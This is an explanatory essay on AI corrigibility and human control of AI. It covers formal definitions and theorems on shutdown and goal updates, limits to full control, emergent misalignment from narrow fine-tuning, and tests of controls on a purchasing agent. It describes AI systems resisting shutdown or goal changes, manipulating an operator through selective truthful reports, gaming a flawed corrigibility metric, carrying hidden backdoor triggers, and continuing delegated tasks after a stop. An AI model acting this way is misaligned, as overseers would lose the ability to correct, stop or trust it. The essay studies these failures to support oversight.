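A user may be satisfied with an agent only because its aims happen to match hers. Carey and Everitt discuss a test called non-obstruction, which they credit to Alexander Turner. It requires that, for each goal in some set, switching the AI on does not reduce how well the user could achieve that goal. The test assumes that she would pursue each goal as well as she actually can, which may include trying to correct the AI or switch it off.

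Imagine a farmer who might want a good wheat harvest or a good fruit harvest. An AI system manages her water supply and diverts most of it from the orchard to the fields. On a scale from 0 to 10, she could achieve the following:

| Her goal | AI off | AI on |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 5 | 8 |
| Fruit | 5 | 3 |

The AI helps her if she wants wheat but obstructs her if she wants fruit. Its average effect is a gain of half a point, but non-obstruction applies to each goal separately, so the extra wheat can't compensate for the lost fruit. If she currently wants wheat, she may not notice the problem until the price of fruit rises.

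If the farmer could switch the AI off in the first week with little loss, she would still achieve nearly 5 with fruit. This is one reason to want corrigibility. A farmer who could get only 4.9 would still fail the strict test, so in practice the test needs a small tolerance. The test also needs a sensible set of goals, because any AI obstructs the goal of never switching on an AI.

Unlike Garrabrant's Ensure and Prevent, non-obstruction takes the AI's behaviour as given and measures how much the person can achieve alongside it.

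Carey and Everitt model a change of mind as a new utility function for the user, along with any resulting change in what she asks for. The agent is non-obstructive if, after each such change, her expected utility is at least as high as it would be under shutdown. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent is obedient and ensures vigilance if and only if it is non-obstructive for every change of mind that preserves vigilance. This restriction excludes cases where the user's new interests make her pay less attention to the agent.

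Half of the proof reuses the argument about harm. After the change of mind, the agent still obeys and the user is still vigilant, so she does at least as well as she would with shutdown. For the other half, suppose the agent would ignore a shutdown request in some situation. We can then invent a user who makes that request and suffers enormously if the agent ignores it, so that she would have been better off with shutdown. This argument works only if we can invent any utility function, however strange. An agent that occasionally disobeys might still not obstruct any goal that a real person is likely to have.

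The theorem distinguishes the two chatbots that gave their users the same average utility. The one that manipulates the user and does the opposite of what she asks leaves her with a utility of −1 if she only wants it to obey her, compared with 0 for shutdown. Carey and Everitt call a system shutdown aligned if it shuts down whenever it should, whether or not it does so by obeying the user. This chatbot is shutdown aligned, but it obstructs a user who changes her mind. A shutdown-aligned system may need less supervision, but the user has less control over it.

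Carey and Everitt's version also compares the agent with shutting it down after it has started to act, whereas the original idea compares it with never switching it on. The purchasing system that got the staff dismissed passes their test, because its average result of −1.8 is better than the −30 from shutdown. It fails the original test, because the company would have been at 0 without the system. The original baseline has a different flaw, which is that an AI that ruined the farm would count as non-obstructive if a flood would otherwise have done slightly more damage.

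### Power to correct an agent freely

Another proposal defines a corrigible agent as one that actively helps its principal (the person or group it answers to) correct the agent's flaws. The principal must be free to make these corrections, and the agent should avoid causing problems the principal didn't foresee. The agent should keep behaving this way even if part of it is damaged. Such an agent would repair a broken off switch, whereas an agent that was merely indifferent to shutdown might not.

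The word "freely" is hard to define. Obstacles to action, such as handcuffs or a locked control room, limit the principal's freedom, and one can measure them by what she is able to do. But she also isn't free if the agent has changed her values or controls how she thinks about her options.

Suppose the purchasing system truthfully tells its operator that the main supplier is late, and she decides to keep the system running, as it predicted. The system may have informed her, or it may have used the delay to distract her from its own mistakes. The message is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what she was trying to decide, what the system left out, and how she would have thought about it otherwise. An agent could avoid manipulating her by staying silent, but then it would be of little help.

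One attempt at a formula measures power instead. It takes the average of

v(outcome when the principal acts on v) − v(outcome when she acts on v′)

where v and v′ are two sets of values chosen independently at random. Power is high if acting on her values tends to satisfy them better than acting on somebody else's. Suppose the principal is equally likely to value tea or coffee, and the drink she values is worth 1 to her and the other 0. A machine that brings whatever she orders gives her a power of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. A machine that always brings tea gives her 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

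The full formula had a serious flaw. The agent could respond to the principal's real values as well as her order, and both terms used v′ as her real values. The first term therefore described a principal who ordered something she didn't want, while the second described one who ordered what she wanted.

An agent could increase its score by lowering the second term. Suppose the machine can also serve mud, which is worth −10 to everyone. It serves mud when her order matches her wishes, and otherwise brings what she orders. Half the time v and v′ are the same and the two terms cancel. The rest of the time the difference between the terms is 1 − (−10) = 11, so the machine scores 5.5 on average, compared with 0.5 for the obedient machine. Since people usually order what they want, it would nearly always serve them mud.

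The formula's proposer later found this flaw and abandoned the formula. Removing the subtracted term avoids the incentive to serve mud, but an agent that receives an unclear order may then gather resources useful for most goals while it waits for clarification. The formula still usefully describes what people want from a corrigible agent, but it isn't a target that a developer could safely maximise.

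### Theorems from 2025 and 2026

*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) extends the idea from shutdown to changes in an agent's goal. It calls a goal corrigible if an agent pursuing it would act the same way whether or not it had a guarantee that updates sent through designated channels would leave its goal unchanged. This must hold from any future state. Suppose a cleaning robot expects to score 10 points by its current goal if it keeps that goal, and only 2 if its owner changes it. An ordinary maximiser would give up as many as 8 points to prevent the update. A robot with a corrigible goal would act as it would with the guarantee, so it would have no reason to give up points to prevent the update.

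The paper describes a transformation that removes an agent's instrumental incentives to preserve its goal, which arise because keeping a goal helps to achieve it. If preserving the goal isn't itself part of the goal, no incentive to preserve it remains. This secures the part of persistence in the working definition that concerns resistance by the system. The agent also need not accept updates from outside the designated channels, which helps with the problem that a tool such as a screwdriver works for whoever picks it up. But the result doesn't show that the system will work well after an update, or that the update will serve the person who sends it.

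*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) covers more of the requirements. In the basic model, an AI assistant can act at once, wait for permission or switch itself off, and can also send messages. Its utility is a weighted sum of five utilities, which reward it, in order of decreasing weight, for waiting, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding effects that close off other options, and doing its task.

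If the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal assistant waits for permission whenever it can. It also leaves the switch as likely to work as before, says only true things, minimizes its impact, and does its task as well as these priorities allow. Suppose the task utility runs from −10 to 10 and the weights are 140, 70, 60, 50 and 1. An assistant that acts without permission loses 280 on the utility for waiting and can gain at most 70 + 120 + 50 + 20 = 260 on the other four, so its total utility is always lower than if it had waited.

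The result holds regardless of what each side knows or how poor the human's judgement is, so it is more robust than the off-switch game's result. It is also less surprising, because the assistant gets a large reward for waiting. Nayebi acknowledges that developers would still have to train a system to represent all five utilities accurately, and describes this as an ordinary machine-learning problem. But this training may be most of the difficulty in getting a system to be obedient and truthful in unfamiliar situations.

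Nayebi's theorem guarantees persistence, as the working definition uses the term, for the human's decision to stop the assistant. It also limits side effects, but it doesn't by itself ensure that the assistant serves anybody's goals. Nayebi proves that a corrigible assistant can be harmful on average and that a beneficial one can be incorrigible. The assistant is certain to do no net harm only if the human is vigilant and shutdown is harmless on average. Carey and Everitt require the agent to keep its user vigilant, whereas Nayebi assumes that the human is vigilant.

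Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can satisfy all of Soares and co-authors' requirements across a class of environments. These environments contain a shutdown action worth 0, a tampering action that replaces all later rewards with a number more than twice the highest ordinary reward, and catastrophes that the reward function mistakenly scores as good. The five weighted utilities also add up to a single number, but they avoid the impossibility mainly because the off-switch game has no tampering action.

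The extension to many rounds is much weaker than the result for one. It allows for errors in the learned utilities and bounds the probability that the assistant will ever act without approval, lie or take an irreversible step. But it requires three safety margins, which depend on the gaps between the weights, each to exceed

2Rγ/(1 − γ)

where R is the sum of the first four weights and the largest possible task reward, and γ is the value the assistant places on the next round relative to the present one. The margin for low impact can't exceed the fourth weight. That weight is less than a quarter of R, since R includes it and three larger ones. The condition therefore fails unless γ is below 1/9, and raising all the weights doesn't help because R rises with them. An assistant that cares so little about the future would have little reason to resist shutdown anyway.

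The bound also loosens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ = 0.1, it multiplies the errors in the learned utilities by about 1.1 billion over ten rounds. Net benefit over many rounds is guaranteed only if every safe step is worth at least the maximum that the task utility allows, and the guarantee then leaves no room for error.

Nayebi shows that no algorithm can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. An agent could run an arbitrary program and misbehave only if the program finished, and no algorithm can determine in general whether a program will finish. Nayebi argues that it is still feasible to check a particular agent over a fixed number of steps.

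In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) doubts how much this kind of work shows about catastrophic risk, because existing arguments and theorems about the difficulty of shutdown need substantial further assumptions and evidence. Thorstad also argues that the proposed technical solutions greatly reduce performance. Both criticisms seem fair when applied to Nayebi, since the impossibility theorem assumes an action that offers an enormous reward for tampering, and an assistant that waits for permission at every step would be slow to use. But a definition of control can still be useful even if resistance to shutdown is unlikely, because it specifies what an overseer should test for.

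### An agent that changes what its overseer wants

Suppose the operator of the purchasing system wants to keep spending low. For months, the system chooses which price comparisons and news stories to put in her reports. They are all accurate, but they gradually persuade her that the company should buy only the best, so she deliberately raises the spending limit. The system stays within the new limit, works as it did before, and buys what she now wants.

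This meets every part of the working definition, as well as Chin and colleagues' requirement that she reliably achieve her goals. Yet the system at least partly controls her. An agent that can change its overseer's goals can satisfy any definition that only requires it to serve those goals.

One could judge the system by the goals she had before it began to influence her, in which case it fails because it made her abandon thrift. But a system that convinced her to spend more by truthfully reporting a dangerous fault in some cheap equipment would also fail by this standard, even though people often want advice because it might change their minds.

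Carey and Everitt's chatbot example avoids the problem by setting the user's values with a coin toss that the chatbot can't affect. Manipulation changes what she requests but not what is good for her, so a manipulated user who fails to ask for a shutdown she needs isn't vigilant, and the definition correctly rejects the chatbot. If the chatbot could change her values, and we judged the result by her new values, a user it had persuaded to love talking to it would count as vigilant when she let it run.

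Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition allows an agent to influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions about matters other than shutdown, as long as the agent does enough good to make letting it continue worthwhile overall. In their example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power.

Non-obstruction handles changed goals better because it judges success by the goal the person started with. Someone who wanted to save money but ended up spending lavishly has done badly by that goal, even if she is pleased with the result. If she would have scored 5 for saving without the system and scores 3 with it, the system has obstructed her.

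But a system can manipulate her and still pass the test if its benefits offset the manipulation. Suppose it finds bargains that would have raised her thrift score to 9, then persuades her to spend until the score is only 6. It passes because 6 is still more than 5. The test also depends on how she would have pursued goals she doesn't have, which nobody can observe.

The definition based on acting freely explicitly excludes manipulation but leaves open which influences count as manipulation. One suggestion is to penalise an agent for any difference between the principal's values and what they would have been without the agent. This would penalise the slow campaign for better supplies, but also the report about dangerous equipment. It would also require knowing how her values would have developed without the agent, which nobody can observe.

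Nayebi's rule against false statements would prevent the system from inventing prices, but not from presenting true ones selectively. The penalty for closing off options might cover some of the effects, but only if the developer had included her openness to cheaper suppliers among the things to preserve. The vigilance assumption doesn't help, because it concerns an overseer who already judges correctly when to stop the assistant.

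*Corrigibility Transformation* removes one motive for manipulation, since an agent with a corrigible goal gains nothing by talking its overseer out of an update. But if the purchasing system's task is to obtain good supplies, a larger budget helps, so the system has a reason to change its overseer's mind about spending even if it would let her change its goal.

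## Why nobody controls every aspect of a system

The operator of the purchasing system watched how much it spent, but not how its reports were changing her taste in supplies. She could start watching for that too, and the system could still affect something else that she hadn't thought of. Only full control, the ability to adjust every aspect of a system intentionally, would remove the problem altogether. A short argument concludes that nobody has full control of any complex system:

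1. To adjust an aspect intentionally, a controller must represent it, have a means of changing it, and foresee roughly what that means will do.
2. Any complex system has aspects for which a given controller fails at least one of these conditions.
3. Full control requires the ability to adjust every aspect intentionally.
4. So no controller has full control of a complex system.

The third line is the definition, so the conclusion follows if the first two are true. To test those two, we need a clearer idea of what it means to do something intentionally.

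### Intention under a description

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man pumping water into a house's cistern after somebody else has poisoned the supply. He is moving his arm, working the pump, filling the cistern, poisoning the household and casting a shadow on a rockery, which are five descriptions of one action. Anscombe tests whether the action is intentional under each description by asking whether the question "Why are you doing that?" calls for a reason. The man can say why he is filling the cistern. If he didn't know about the poison, he has no reason to give for poisoning the household, so he is doing that unintentionally.

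In a 1963 example from Donald Davidson, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and illuminates the room, and so alerts a prowler he doesn't know about. Davidson holds that the man performs a single action, which is intentional under every description except the one about the prowler.

Each description picks out a different thing that the man affects. He adjusts the light, but the prowler's alarm is a side effect, a change he causes without aiming at it under any description. He may also foresee a side effect without aiming at it, such as an increase in his electricity bill. The bill is still within his control, because he could raise it by turning on every lamp in the house. The prowler's alarm isn't within his control as long as he has no idea that anyone is there. If a neighbour tells him, he can use the same switch to frighten the prowler off. He can then control more than before, although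 only his knowledge has changed.

### Representing, changing and foreseeing an aspect

A controller can represent many aspects of a system together. For example, a man who carries a jar of sand across a room can move ten thousand grains on purpose by thinking of them as "all the sand", without thinking of any one grain. But this only lets him move the grains as a group. Full control includes being able to send one particular grain to the left and the rest to the right, and to do that he would have to single out that grain.

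A controller needs a means of changing an aspect, but the means can be indirect. A tenant who can't change the temperature difference between two identical rooms with their single valve can open a window in one room or pay a plumber to fit a second valve. The lack of a means is therefore often temporary, though it is sometimes permanent, since nobody can change what a system did yesterday.

The requirement of foresight is too strong. Another of Davidson's examples is a man who presses hard on his pen to make ten legible carbon copies. He isn't confident that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is making ten copies intentionally. A tenant with a thermometer can get her room to 20 degrees by trial and error, without foreseeing what any particular turn of the valve will do. A better requirement is that the controller either foresee roughly what her means will do or detect the result in time to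 correct it. This makes the first premise more plausible but the second harder to defend, because there must now be some aspect of the system that the controller can't represent, has no means of changing, or can neither foresee nor correct.

Whether anyone can control every aspect of a system depends on what counts as an aspect. Yampolskiy says that a tic-tac-toe program that doesn't learn is "in every sense fully controllable", because programmers can verify its source code. This is true if the program's aspects are the moves it makes, but not if they include the exact temperature of the chip it runs on or the number of dust particles on the case. If any feature counts, nobody fully controls even a teacup, and the argument that nobody controls every aspect of a system is sound but uninteresting.

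The second premise can hold even if we count only features of a system's own settings. A panel with 100 on/off switches, any of which the operator can flip, has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 10³⁰. A yes-or-no feature of the panel is a rule that sorts these states into those that have the feature and those that don't. Some rules are short, such as "an odd number of switches are on". But there are far more rules than short sentences, and most rules have no statement much shorter than a list of 10³⁰ yes-or-no answers, one for each state. Nobody can represent such a feature, so although the operator can flip every switch, nobody can set out to give the panel that feature, nor would anyone want to.

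Systems that adapt pose a more practical problem. *Complex systems are hard to control* identifies two hallmarks of complex systems. Their large-scale behaviour doesn't reduce easily to small-scale behaviour, and their parts continually respond to each other in feedback loops. The paper's examples include pathogens that evolve drug resistance, firms that relocate to avoid regulation, and a government conservation campaign that fashion brands turn into marketing. The officials behind such a campaign can model public attitudes and have a way to influence them, but they can't foresee how everyone else will respond. Governments may still be able to control some of the results. For example, a government that can't predict how each firm will react to an emissions tax can measure total emissions and change the tax rate.

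### Access to every weight

Nobody could make a large neural network more polite by picking the right weights by hand, even though anyone who has the file can set any weight to any value. The weights are the numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. A model can have 32 billion of them, and a person who spent one second looking at each would need about a thousand years.

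Developers instead choose examples of the behaviour they want and a score for how well the model matches them. An algorithm called gradient descent then calculates which direction to change each weight to improve the score, moves all the weights slightly in those directions at once, and repeats.

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued in the essay *AI is easy to control* that people have far more control over AI than over one another. Parents can't adjust a child's brain directly, so they rely on rewards, punishments and good examples, and even these crude methods mostly work. Developers can calculate changes to the model itself and run the same experiment many times, resetting the model's memory so that it can't adapt to them. Pope and Belrose expect that gradient descent would tend to remove an AI's secret plan to kill people, because the circuitry used for the plan could do more to improve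 its training score if used for something else. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose*, accepts that developers can read and change every weight, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. But he points out that if a language model reliably outputs "apple" where one might have expected "banana", finding a satisfying explanation could take decades, whereas an aeroplane's designers could probably explain fairly quickly why it tended to pitch left in thin air. This counts against full control because developers have an excellent means of changing a model but a poor representation of what they are changing.

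Byrnes's main objection is that Pope and Belrose's evidence comes from language models, and future AI may work differently. He expects systems that, like brains, change their own weights as they think. Even reading the morning newspaper would change such a system, so earlier experiments would have tested a version that no longer exists. Belrose replied that developers can let the system learn during the experiments and see what happens, cut its reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language, or restore an earlier version. Another commenter, Kaj Sotala, added that a year spent closely studying a person would still be useful after that person read a newspaper. Byrnes answered that a newspaper is the wrong comparison, because he expects AI systems to spend years learning new jobs in settings that nobody could test in advance.

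Belrose seems right that continued learning doesn't make experiments worthless, and that being able to restore an earlier version is a large advantage. But restoring it helps only if somebody has noticed a problem. Sam Marks, commenting on the same dispute, worried about training in which the human presses a thumbs-up button exactly when she is happy. A model that understands its situation could come to aim at her happiness or at the button, and it would get the same score either way, so the trainer may be instilling a different goal from the one she means to reward.

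A made-up model with two weights shows how a developer with precise access can still cause side effects. Suppose the sum w₁ + w₂ measures some tendency in the code the model writes, and w₁ alone measures the same tendency in its advice. The developer wants to raise the coding measure by 2 and leave advice as it is. She could do this by adding 2 to w₂. But if she trains only on coding examples, gradient descent adds 1 to each weight, because both affect the code equally. The coding measure rises by 2, but the advice measure also rises by 1. She could have prevented this by including examples of advice in the training, but only if she had anticipated that advice might change.

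### Training that changed more than its target

Something similar happens in real models. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 coding tasks. In each task, a user asked for help and the assistant replied with code that had a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The training worked, and the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on tasks it hadn't seen, which the original model rarely did.

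The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. It suggested that a bored user look through the medicine cabinet for expired drugs that might make him woozy, and that a user who had had enough of her husband consider hiring a hitman. When asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, it answered that AI should enslave humans. The model gave what Betley and colleagues call misaligned answers 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model never did. They call this effect emergent misalignment.

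Three comparisons help narrow down the cause. Models trained the same way on secure code didn't show the effect. Neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests, which the insecure-code models usually still refused. The most informative comparison used the same insecure code but changed the user's message to ask for flawed code, for instance to teach a class. These models didn't become broadly misaligned either. Betley and colleagues suggest that the assistant's apparent intention in the examples made the difference. The models seem to have learned different things depending on whether the assistant was sabotaging a program or helping someone teach.

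Training on data other than code can also cause the effect. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil, had it continue sequences of numbers, and trained GPT-4o on the sequences without the instruction. The numbers often had unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The resulting models also gave misaligned answers, mainly when the questions were formatted like the training data. The article reviews follow-up studies by other researchers, some of whom got the effect from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, with misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Others got it from subtly harmful legal and security advice, or from examples of a model cheating to get a high score. Training on mistaken answers written by people also caused broad misalignment, but that result is harder to interpret because those models tended to become incoherent too.

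Among the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code, weaker ones rarely gave misaligned answers, while GPT-4.1, the newest they tested, gave them about half the time. The misalignment also appeared in a base model, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to be a helpful assistant. That counts against the theory that the misalignment comes from how a particular company trains its assistants.

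Such changes are easy to miss. If each answer had a 20% chance of being misaligned, someone who read five answers would find nothing wrong about a third of the time. Asking for answers as Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers, even in models that had seemed normal. The researchers also produced models that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, so a tester who didn't know the trigger could ask many ordinary questions without discovering the misbehavior.

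A developer who stops training early to avoid misalignment may give up part of the skill she is training for. Betley and colleagues tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct after every ten steps of training. Before step 40, models trained on insecure code were already writing different code from models trained on secure code. Their tendencies to choose misaligned answers began to diverge only around step 40, and the intended skill kept improving after that.

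These experiments are good evidence that deliberately changing one aspect of a model can unintentionally change many others. They don't show that nobody can control those other aspects. Developers who know about the effect can test for it, and the comparison with requested code suggests a way to teach a model to write flawed code without causing these wider changes. So far, though, developers have something closer to a rule of thumb than an understanding, because how the behaviour spreads across tasks "remains unclear", according to a Nature Asia summary of the research.

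### Too few responses

Better understanding might let developers foresee such side effects, but even a controller who understood the system perfectly would face other limits. One is Ashby's law of requisite variety, which sets a minimum number of different responses a controller needs.

Suppose six kinds of fault can occur in a factory, and the operator has two buttons, A and B. The table gives the outcome, labeled p to u, for each combination of fault and button.

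| Fault | Button A | Button B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p | s |
| 2 | q | t |
| 3 | r | u |
| 4 | s | p |
| 5 | t | q |
| 6 | u | r |

The operator wants the same outcome every time, say p. She can get p for faults 1 and 4 but not for the rest. The best she can do is press A for the first three faults and B for the others, which limits the outcomes to p, q and r.

No other plan does better. With six faults and two buttons, she has to use one of the buttons for at least three faults. No outcome appears twice in the same column, so those three faults lead to three different outcomes. In general, if no response produces the same outcome for two different disturbances, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. The operator would therefore need at least six buttons to guarantee a single outcome. The proof assumes perfect information and unlimited speed, as Brcic and Yampolskiy note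 in their survey of impossibility results. Both assumptions favour the controller, so a real one will usually do worse.

The condition about keeping disturbances distinct often fails. If a third button shuts the factory down, all six faults may lead to the same outcome, so a single response handles all six. An off switch is valuable because it avoids Ashby's limit by making the differences between faults irrelevant, though it also stops the factory's work.

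The law doesn't always prevent a simpler mind from controlling a more complex one, though people sometimes take it to. It does so only if the complexity produces disturbances to the outcome the controller cares about, and if different disturbances lead to different outcomes under each of her responses. A fence can keep a dog in a garden, even though the dog's brain is far more complicated than the fence.

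### Too little information

Having enough responses doesn't help a controller who can't tell which one she needs. Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd made this exact in 2000, using entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If N outcomes are equally likely, their entropy is log₂N, so six equally likely faults have an entropy of about 2.58 bits. Touchette and Lloyd's bound is

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

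Here ΔH(closed) is how much a controller that observes the system can reduce the system's entropy, and ΔH(open) is the largest reduction possible without observing it. I is the information, in bits, that the controller's action carries about the system's state. Each bit of information allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Suppose the factory now has six buttons, enough to bring every fault to the same outcome, and each button still turns different faults into different outcomes. The operator can't see which fault has occurred. She has only a warning light that shows whether it is one of the first three or one of the last three, which is one bit of information. Without the light, she can't reduce the entropy, because pressing the same button every time leaves six equally likely outcomes. With it, she can reduce the entropy by at most 1 bit, from 2.58 to 1.58, which corresponds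 to three equally likely outcomes. This is no better than she could do with two buttons when she could see every fault.

In Brcic and Yampolskiy's summary of the result, only information observed from a system can reduce its entropy. This omits the open term, the reduction possible without observation, which can be large. If a tenant sets her valve correctly, her rooms will settle at 20 degrees whatever temperature they started at, even if she has no thermometer. Systems that settle by themselves therefore need much less observation.

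The bound also helps explain why access to a model's weights can give a developer less control than it seems to. Information counts only if it affects what she does. If she copies all 32 billion weights to a disk but can't tell from them whether the model is honest, they give her little control over its honesty.

### Yampolskiy's case against controlling advanced AI

Ashby's law and the information bound limit particular controllers in particular circumstances. Yampolskiy makes the much stronger claim that nobody will be able to control advanced AI safely. He considers the hardest case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because he thinks developers will have to face it eventually and may get only one attempt. He argues that if people keep making the decisions, they may give contradictory or malicious orders, but if they hand the decisions over to the AI, they are no longer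 in control.

The passenger in the self-driving car could avoid this problem by giving up a little control for a lot of safety. Yampolskiy tries to rule out such trades for a superintelligence by adding the premise that anything less than complete safety isn't enough, because a superintelligence could cause human extinction. He writes that "there is no such thing as partial safety" when extinction is possible.

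An argument that complete safety is unattainable doesn't show how large the remaining risk is. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction and a one-in-two chance both fall short of complete safety, but the second is far worse. Yampolskiy himself says the best people can hope for is safer AI, so he accepts that some systems would be safer than others.

Contradictory orders are a weaker consideration. A machine ordered to disobey that very order can neither obey nor disobey it, but the defect is in the order, which doesn't describe anything the machine could do. A tenant who tells her thermostat to keep the room both above and below 20 degrees won't get what she asked for, but she still controls the heating. In their own survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy classify the proof that AI is uncontrollable as not rigorous and as holding "under degenerate conditions".

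In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider reaches a similar conclusion. Haider defines complete control as fully predicting an AI system's actions and ensuring that it meets every safety requirement, then argues from five constraints, including incomputability and unverifiability, that this is unattainable. The conclusion is plausible, but it concerns a very demanding kind of control. Like Nayebi's undecidability result, the best-known theorems of this sort, such as Rice's theorem, do not prevent engineers from checking a particular program.

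Yampolskiy also puts the burden of proof on those who think the control problem is solvable. He says that nobody has published a proof that it is, and that computer scientists normally check that a problem isn't unsolvable before they invest in it. He quotes several people who disagree. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, says that early failures to solve a problem are poor evidence that it is impossible. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people will solve it in time, points out that a claim of impossibility covers every approach anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample would refute it. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter note that the designers have an advantage because they choose the system's goals. These arguments don't prove that control is possible, but they suggest that the lack of a proof on either side should leave people uncertain, and uncertainty about extinction is already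 a good reason for caution.

Yampolskiy quotes an argument that applies however intelligent the system is. Even if developers build an AI system and prove that it is safe, someone could copy the program, remove whatever makes it safe and distribute the result, or another group could independently build an unsafe system. Controlling one AI system therefore doesn't mean controlling all of them. As a proof that control is impossible, the argument assumes that nobody can prevent the distribution or withstand the results, which is an open question about policing and defence. Byrnes doesn't argue that control is impossible, but he thinks the worry is serious. He says that even if controlling AI had an easy technical solution, some people wouldn't use it because they want a system that pursues a goal relentlessly, think it wrong to build subservient minds, or are curious to see what happens.

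### The argument from what machines need

Forrest Landry, a systems theorist, and Remmelt Ellen begin with the physical needs of machines. They consider an AI system that is fully autonomous, meaning that it keeps learning and also makes and replaces its own parts without human help. Their argument has roughly five steps:

1. The parts of such a system vary, because it keeps learning new code and can't make perfect copies of its hardware.
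2. Parts that affect their surroundings in ways that help similar parts last or multiply become more common, whatever the system's goals are.
3. Machines and people need different surroundings. Making computer chips takes extreme heat, for example, while human bodies need something near room temperature.
4. Any method of control has to detect effects, compare them with a goal and correct them, and it can keep track of only a tiny share of the effects that the parts have.
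5. The effects it misses therefore build up until people can no longer survive.

The fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth, since a thermostat controls a room's temperature without tracking the air currents. An AI system with the goal of keeping the earth habitable could measure temperature, oxygen and the level of known poisons without following every molecule its factories released. Landry and Ellen would answer that countless other conditions matter too, and that no built-in method could cover them all. That may be true, but they would also have to show that a harmful change would go undetected until it was too late to reverse.

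Selection is also weaker than it appears in the second step. It requires differences that parts pass on to their successors. Engineers can copy code exactly and discard any copy that fails a check, and an AI system could do the same. This wouldn't remove the changes that come from learning, but it would slow selection, perhaps by a very large factor. One critic points out that the Hindu majority in India has long refrained from eating cattle despite the obvious advantages, which suggests that a capable species can resist such incentives for many generations. Ellen objects that machines, unlike people, can replace and redesign their own parts, but that ability could also help a machine preserve its restraint.

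The argument deserves attention as a warning about a possible long-term trend, but it isn't yet a proof. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Ellen describes impossibility theorems as something researchers in this field aim to verify. In June 2025, formalising the topic was still one of the aims of the *Limits to Control Workshop*, whose participants included Landry and Yampolskiy.

### Controlling only what matters

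Even if nobody fully controls any complex system, that isn't obviously a problem. The working definition doesn't require full control, and Chin and colleagues don't even require direct control over AI systems. Anyone who infers a dangerous loss of control from incomplete control must therefore show that people's goals depend on some of the uncontrolled aspects.

This reply seems correct, so the argument that full control is impossible gives no reason for alarm. But the reply helps a controller in practice only if she can tell which aspects she needs to control, or can manage without knowing.

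A person can control a system without fully understanding it if she can measure the outcome she cares about and correct it in time, as a thermostat does with temperature. This works less well when the measurement is poor. Chin and colleagues mention readings that are distorted or too coarse to show a change, and indicators that lag behind it. It fails when the first sign of trouble is irreversible damage.

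An operator can also limit how a system affects the world. Suppose a company's purchasing system can spend money only through one account, and the bank enforces a spending limit that the system can't change. The operator can then cap the company's losses without knowing anything about the system's aims or inner workings.

Knowing what matters is harder when a system's aspects are connected in ways nobody has discovered. Before the experiments on emergent misalignment, a developer training a model to write insecure code would have had no reason to check its views on marriage. A controller's goals can also change, as the polar scientist's did when she became allergic to nuts. And a system that learns can find a new route to an outcome after its operator has made her list.

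Before switching on the purchasing system, its operator could make a fairly good list of everything it could send out and what each output could affect. The list would include orders and payments. It would also have to include the reports the system sent her, which seemed to be a way to check the system but turned out to change what she wanted.

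## What the definitions require of human oversight of AI

A list of what the purchasing system can send out shows its operator where to look for trouble. She also needs to know what she can do about it. The working definition gives her three questions to ask:

- Which aspects of the system can she adjust on purpose?
- Does a change hold while the system keeps working?
- Does the result serve her goals?

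Nobody has full control of a complex system, so the answers will never be yes for every aspect, and she has to ask about particular controls. Suppose the purchasing system has three controls. A stop button ends the program and cancels its access to the company's account. A permission list, which the system can't edit, names the suppliers it may pay, and the bank checks every payment against the list. Finally, the model reads a written instruction at the start of each task, telling it to ask her before ordering anything that costs more than €500.

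### Three controls on one agent

The stop button lets the operator change only whether the system runs. The permission list lets her change who gets the company's money, but not what the system buys from them. The instruction has by far the widest range, because she can use it to change almost anything she can put into words, from the price limit to the tone of the emails. She should also check who else can use each control, since a colleague who can add suppliers to the list partly controls the company's spending too.

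To test whether the stop button works, she should press it on an ordinary working day and then check the bank's records and the suppliers' order books. A message that the system has stopped isn't enough, because an order sent a minute earlier will still arrive. If the system has passed a task to another program that keeps running, it hasn't stopped in the sense that Carey and Everitt's shutdown instructability requires. She should also switch the system back on, since it may buy the same paper twice if it has forgotten its half-finished orders.

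The bank enforces the permission list, so it holds whatever the model does. But the list is more likely to interfere with the system's work. If the operator removes the only toner supplier from the list, the change lasts and the printers stop.

Nothing outside the model enforces the written instruction, so she has to find out how often the system follows it. Suppose she runs 200 trial orders above €500, and the system asks for her approval every time. A system that fails to ask 1.5% of the time would still pass this trial about once in twenty attempts. At 40 such orders a day, it would place an average of three unapproved orders in a five-day week. The trial also covers only the conditions she tested, so she would learn more by including long tasks, urgent orders and days when she is slow to answer.

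All three controls can work without serving her goals. If she approves 40 requests a day by reflex, requiring her approval no longer protects the company. The chairs she approves may be cheap and collapse within a month. The system's reports can also change what she wants, so she should write down her goals before she switches it on and judge the results partly from other sources.

| Control | What she can adjust | What can go wrong with the change | What it leaves open |
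|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button | Whether the system runs | Earlier orders and delegated tasks continue | Everything the system does while running |
| Permission list | Whom it can pay | The system loses a supplier it needs | What it buys from approved suppliers |
| Written instruction | Almost anything she can describe | The model doesn't follow it | Whether she judges the requests well |

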